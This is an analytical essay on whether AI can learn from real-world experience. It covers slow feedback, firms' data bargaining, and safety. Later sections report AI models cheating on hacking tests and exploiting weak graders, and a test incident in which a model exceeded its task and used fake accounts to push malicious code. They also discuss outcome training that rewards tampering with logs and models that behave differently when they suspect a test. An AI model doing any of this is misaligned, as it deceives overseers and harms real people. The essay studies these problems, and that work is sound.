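Running a thousand copies of a model provides a thousand results, but a year-long test still takes a year. A developer that releases a new model every three months would have released four newer ones by the time the first test ended. If it started a year-long test with each release, it would eventually get results every three months, each about a model released a year earlier. How much this delay matters depends on whether lessons about last year's model still apply to this year's.

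Real-world deployment may not supply a true signal, because it changes the task. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. Similarly, a support department's records show how to calm people who write their own complaints, so they could become less useful once customers send AI agents to argue for them. The first hundred firms with AI managers will compete mostly against firms with human managers, so their results won't show what happens when every competitor has the same AI.

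Developers can avoid the wait by using earlier signals, but these are proxies again:

| Signal | Typical wait | How it can improve while the service gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Seconds | The system flatters people |
| Edit stays in the code | An hour | The system attempts only safe edits |
| Customer doesn't write again | Days | The customer has given up |
| Customer renews | A year | The company makes cancelling difficult |

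Early signals can still be worth using. Suppose a company compares 100 ways of running a department by a quick signal that has a correlation of 0.6 with the five-year result. If both are normally distributed, the way that scores best on the signal will have a five-year result that is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That is about as good as trying ten ways for five years and keeping the best. But training against the quick signal for five years could easily destroy the correlation.

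It makes sense to train on quick signals and use slow results to check whether the quick ones still work. Jackson and colleagues expect their own feedback to arrive less often but be clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will be judging finished work. Davidson, writing for Forethought, suggests getting more from a long task by rewarding each step instead of giving a single reward after hundreds or thousands of steps. But somebody would have to judge whether a step was helpful before knowing the outcome, which is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

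### How long it would take to collect the data

Davidson says that 1,000 people recording a job for four months would produce 300 years of experience (the exact figure is 333). Covering a thousand kinds of job would take a million people, and paying each $10,000 would cost $10 billion. That seems affordable for an industry whose leading companies, according to Transformer, already spend billions a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing.

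He presents the four months as what could happen if the whole world cooperated. If a skill is specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the person in that role, which would be slower. Allowing for such obstacles, he guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

Reed expects small frictions to add several years. His estimate differs from Davidson's partly because they assume different numbers of rounds of recording, training and trial. If each round takes six months and the first mostly works, Davidson's estimate of a year is plausible. If it takes six rounds to learn what to record and how to use it, the process takes three years. Different jobs can go through their rounds at the same time, so having many jobs need not add to the delay. Neither man has much evidence about the number of rounds, because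 nobody has tried this with a learner as efficient as the one Davidson expects.

Sceptics often point to self-driving cars, which had to learn slowly because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. Davidson's side can answer that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. A learner as efficient as the teenager would have avoided much of the delay. (The teenager has also had some 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, but an AI system would start with a great deal of related experience too.)

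However, faster learning doesn't solve the separate problem of proving that an AI has learned to drive safely. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than that. People let teenagers drive after a short test because they know roughly how safely teenagers drive and accept the risk, but nobody has that knowledge about a new kind of AI.

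The comparison is therefore strong for work where a rare mistake is disastrous, such as running a chemical plant, but weak for bookkeeping, where an accountant can find and correct an error the next month. Silver and Sutton, who advocate learning from experience, also expect that the time needed for real-world trials will act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

### Why firms may refuse to share

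Companies might keep their data to themselves, which Davidson considers a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to record it. A firm that knows something its competitors don't would be giving it away by helping to train an AI they could use. Davidson says the most successful sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data. The archives now on sale come largely from companies that are closing or bankrupt and have no competitive advantage left to protect.

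He gives two reasons why companies still in business might agree. An AI company could pay a firm more than it ever expects to earn, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than inside one business. Or the two could sign an exclusive deal in which the AI company trains a model on the firm's data and only that firm may use the model. He finds the second reason more convincing.

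Exclusive deals would slow learning. Forty support staff recording their work for four months produce 13 years of experience, not 333, and the model would learn from the results of only one company's decisions. The deals could also fail because a firm doesn't trust the AI company to honour them, or because employees resist training their replacement. Davidson thinks legal barriers matter less, since companies already give sensitive data to cloud providers and could keep the training inside their own systems, but he concedes they might cause real delay in heavily regulated industries.

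Bargaining can fail even when everybody could gain. In Davidson's example, the sandwich industry consists of Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp, which each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's yearly profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the one thing still missing and can take $4. That leaves the other two with at most $1 between them, down from $2, so no pair wants to sell without the third. If all three sell and share the profits equally, each gets $3 but would do better by holding out for $4. Under any other division, at least one firm gets less than $3 and has even more reason to hold out.

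Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. One solution would be a contract that takes effect only if all three firms sign. A firm that refused would then keep its $1 and have no chance of $4. It could still demand more than a third of the gains, though, and a competition regulator might object to the arrangement. The example also depends on each firm having something the others can't supply. If three bakeries had similar records, the AI company could buy from whichever was cheapest.

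Some data may also be easier to replace than its owners think. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's former head of research Bob McGrew, argues that much proprietary data comes from labour that AI can now repeat, such as calling customers or conducting surveys. It makes an exception for information that customers trust a firm to use on their behalf, like their financial portfolios. Reed, by contrast, thinks the owners of data have far more power than they realise, and sees this as an opportunity for Europe, with its long record of science and industry.

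Davidson expects competition to overcome most refusals to adopt AI, because once one company adopts it, its rivals will find it hard not to. That pressure is much weaker on hospitals, schools and government departments, which is presumably why he limits his forecast to competitive industries.

An AI company that can't get the records it wants could also go into the business itself. Reed thinks OpenAI or Anthropic might do best by taking over industries one after another and running each from end to end. The company could then collect all the data it was able to record without negotiating with anyone. But if it bought and reorganised a manufacturer in 2027, it would still have to wait until 2032 for the five-year results.

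## What a gap between scores and real ability means for safety

If AI systems improved themselves in isolation and ended up worse at real work than their scores suggested, they would disappoint whoever paid for them, but the effect on safety would depend on what they could still do well. Reed thinks the gap would be good news because the systems would be much less capable than they looked. Some of his readers think the systems could be bad at most jobs and still be good at the few that make them dangerous.

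### The reassuring reading

Reed imagines a misaligned system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, that breaks out of a data centre after a year of improving its own algorithms. He expects it to fail early, as he does in the strategy board game Twilight Imperium, where he is already losing badly by the second round. Marklund and colleagues' theorem partly fits this hope, since in their model a badly chosen objective is dangerous only when a competent system pursues it.

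Reed writes that AI companies, in their safety frameworks, used to judge the risk of losing control by whether a model could copy itself and adapt without help. During 2024 and 2025 they shifted towards whether it could automate AI research, and policy researchers took up "internal deployment", a company's use of its own models. Reed thinks this focus "may well be misplaced". He argues that if new abilities come mainly from customers and from data about real work, governments should give more attention to where companies deploy AI and who owns the data. He also wants people to consider when it would be desirable for an AI company to take over a whole industry.

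A slower path would also give people time to prepare. Transformer notes that people who expect AI to overcome the data shortage quickly tend to be the most worried about the result, and many would welcome a delay. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* compared pushing back his forecast by a few years to getting a better prognosis from a doctor, though he has since moved the forecast 11 months earlier. One of Reed's readers adds that a head start in automated research would be less decisive in a race between the United States and China, because China could catch up by deploying AI more widely. That would weaken a common argument for rushing.

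I think the weakest claim is that the world would see progress coming. Another reader points out that AI companies seem to get more of their specialised data by working directly with experts than from their customers. Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records went through a public court, but a company can hire thousands of experts or buy a private archive without telling anyone. Needing outside data would slow a company down, but it wouldn't necessarily make its progress visible.

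### Dangerous without being able to run a company

Reed's readers mainly object that an AI system doesn't need a perfect strategy to be dangerous, only one good enough to beat the people trying to stop it. That might take much less than the ability to run companies and win elections. If simulated practice made a system far better than people at some combination of hacking, persuasion, planning, copying itself and AI research, people might be unable to stop it despite its remaining weaknesses.

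This is a serious objection because some of the dangerous abilities are also among the easiest to practise in a data centre:

| Ability | How a sealed data centre could check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a network | Build a copy and see whether the AI retrieves a protected file | Defenders who react in unexpected ways |
| AI research | Train a model and test it | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
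| Persuasion | Score messages with a simulated audience | How real people respond |
| Running a company | Simulate a company | Much of what decides whether a real one succeeds |

Success in hacking, as in mathematics, is easier to check than success in management, because the AI either gets the file or doesn't. Hacking scores can still mislead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in a set of hacking tests. But a tester can find the cheating by reading the logs, without waiting five years for the result. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. These uneven abilities are roughly what worries Reed's readers.

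A test in July 2026 gave a small example of how a system with this profile can cause harm without knowing how to manage a firm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's usual hacking safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

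Reed's board game is also a misleading comparison in one respect. He gets one attempt, and everybody at the table can see his fleets lose. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of breaking into any given company. If its failures go unnoticed, it has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. If its first failure gets it shut down, its chance stays at 10%. For attacks like this, whether defenders notice a failed attempt could matter more than whether the system has practised in the real world.

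Internal use of AI has also begun to affect the pace of research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, said that the company's measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in its pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's decision that the new model had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk, citing METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Reed is right that governments should also look at deployment, but they have good reason to keep watching what happens inside AI companies when it comes to hacking and AI research, where a company can test its models without any customers.

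### A society steered by what it can measure

Wide deployment has dangers of its own. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure over a short time from goals that aren't. For example, someone can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. But they can't rely on trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because his vote doesn't show whether the advice was good.

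Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal. Companies pursuing profit would at first serve customers better, but eventually they would gain more by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would make the public feel safer by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving.

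For a while people would notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the system grew more complex, they would need AI to help with that too, and would have to train that AI on something measurable. Christiano thinks people might never all agree at any one time that things had gone wrong, partly because they would in fact be getting richer for some time. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

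Christiano's story assumes fairly broad deployment, which is what Reed hopes for, and this complicates the reassuring reading. Reed's path would make a sudden surprise from a data centre less likely but expose more institutions to optimisation against their own measures. Christiano adds that he would be scared even if the change took several years.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't treat any of its objections as decisive. Much depends on whether machine learning favours easily measured goals more than existing institutions do. Machine learning could also make some hard goals easier to measure. A support department that now checks a few cases could have an AI system ask every customer six months later whether the fault came back. The answers would be a better proxy than closed tickets, and collecting them used to be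 too expensive. This kind of follow-up wouldn't help much with Bob's vote, since even Bob may not know years later whether he chose well.

### Training that rewards hiding problems

In a later online discussion, Christiano explained how training on outcomes could make AI systems hide their mistakes. A business can judge its AI's code by process, by reading the code and the AI's reasons for it, or by outcome, by running the code and watching what users report in the first hour. Judging by outcome often works better, so competition pushes businesses towards it. But it also rewards code that tampers with the logs, or that fakes or destroys users' reports.

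If the business discovers some of this tampering weeks later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that people catch. Both lessons fit the training data equally well.

Suppose a business has 100 candidate systems, of which 5 never tamper, 5 tamper only when nobody will find out, and 90 tamper carelessly. In each round, it catches and discards 30% of the remaining careless ones. After 20 rounds, the share of systems caught per round has fallen from 27% to about 0.2%, and hardly any careless ones remain, but about half of the survivors still tamper whenever they can get away with it. The process did not favour honest systems over careful tamperers, so the result depends on how common each kind was at the start. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is a mild real case, since visible signs of shortcuts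 fell while unmentioned shortcuts rose.

The same problem arises for systems that want influence for its own sake. In a 2019 essay, Christiano argues that they would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence, and that giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice a good strategy. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They might be common, since many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to fake it.

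One reader of Christiano's argument replied that a business has a strong reason to fix an AI that misbehaves because it bears much of the cost, as it does with a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts. Christiano agreed that businesses would probably adopt a fairly easy technical solution if one existed. Without one, he expected strong pressure to train away each visible problem, because doing so is quick and removes the immediate annoyance. He "wildly" guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

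### Can AI do the alignment research?

AI companies hope AI will help with these problems by taking over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Parts of this work are easy to score. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built an agent that investigates other models for hidden goals and tested it on a model in which they had planted one. Because they knew the goal, they could count how often the agent found it. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

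But a planted goal is a proxy for goals that a model might pick up by accident. An agent could become excellent at finding planted goals and still miss accidental ones. By 2026 Anthropic was using a largely automated audit in its release tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one part of it, in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. This kind of audit can cover far more transcripts than people could read, but there is no planted goal to check the scores against.

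Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that conceptual alignment research, such as judging whether an argument about future AI systems is sound, is much harder to evaluate than experimental work. Kirgis and colleagues' question about language models' personas was close to conceptual research, and the agents working on it struggled with judgement rather than engineering.

Automation could therefore speed up AI capabilities research more than alignment research. For example, if checking results still happens at human speed, and makes up 10% of the work in capabilities research but 40% in alignment research, automating the rest could make capabilities research at most 10 times faster and alignment research at most 2.5 times faster.

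I made up those shares, and capabilities research also depends on judgements that nobody can score quickly. But failures in alignment research can be harder to detect. When a method for making models more capable fails, the model usually does badly on a test, whereas a failed method for making models honest may leave them looking more honest than before. So I expect AI to help a great deal with building tools and running experiments, and less with deciding whether a system is safe enough to trust.

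### Safety tests as proxies

A safety test measures how a model behaves in the test (M), while developers want to know how it will behave in use (G). The test is a good guide if the model behaves the same way in both, which is easier to assume when the model can't tell them apart. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The model therefore had information it could use to tell tests from real use, whether or not it did so.

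Newer models often reason about whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 such cases and sees no misconduct. If the model would behave the same way in use, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of misconduct in similar situations is below about 0.3%. If suspicion might have changed its behaviour, the tester can rely only on the 40 cases where the model showed no such suspicion. With the same confidence, those cases show only that the rate is below about 7%, and they are unlikely to be a random sample.

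The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it believed it was. It doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, or that the model would behave badly in real use. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model has the same suspicion in real tasks. If that rate is 96% too, the suspicion doesn't help the model tell tests from real use, but if it is only 10%, the model can distinguish them fairly well.

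Experiments that change what a model believes are more informative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduces that behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a programming environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

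The line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 in environments built to tempt models into cheating. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its test scores improved much more than its behavior did.

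Developers can't solve this by counting how often a model mentions being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's audit therefore looks inside the model, and it found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI companies, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings to deal with the problem.

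Models also make the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A model that believes nothing is real can therefore behave worse in a test than it would in use, or harm real people it has mistaken for part of a test.

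This makes bad conduct in a test more informative than good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation is simulated, because that claim may be wrong. Good conduct is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Developers could help settle this by running the same cases while raising and lowering the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If its conduct hardly changed, they could trust the tests more, even if the model recognised every one.
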